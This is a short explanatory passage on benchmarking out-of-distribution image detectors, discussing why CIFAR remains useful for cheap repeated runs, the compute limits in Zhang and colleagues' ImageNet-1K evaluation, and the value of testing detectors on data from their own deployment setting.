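CIFAR is still useful because experiments on it take little computing power, so researchers can repeat them. Zhang and colleagues trained each CIFAR network on a single graphics card and repeated every run three times. On ImageNet-1K they reported one run per method and left out three training methods, including CSI, that needed more computing power than they had. Studying training length, random variation or the choice of training outliers requires training many networks, which a small research group can do on CIFAR. ImageNet-200 is a compromise, with larger images and more classes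 than CIFAR but the same small type of network.

Testing a detector on the kind of images it will process in practice gives better evidence that it will work there than testing it on CIFAR. A hospital or factory could train its own classifier several times and test it on outliers from its own equipment, using CIFAR as a quick first check that the code works.
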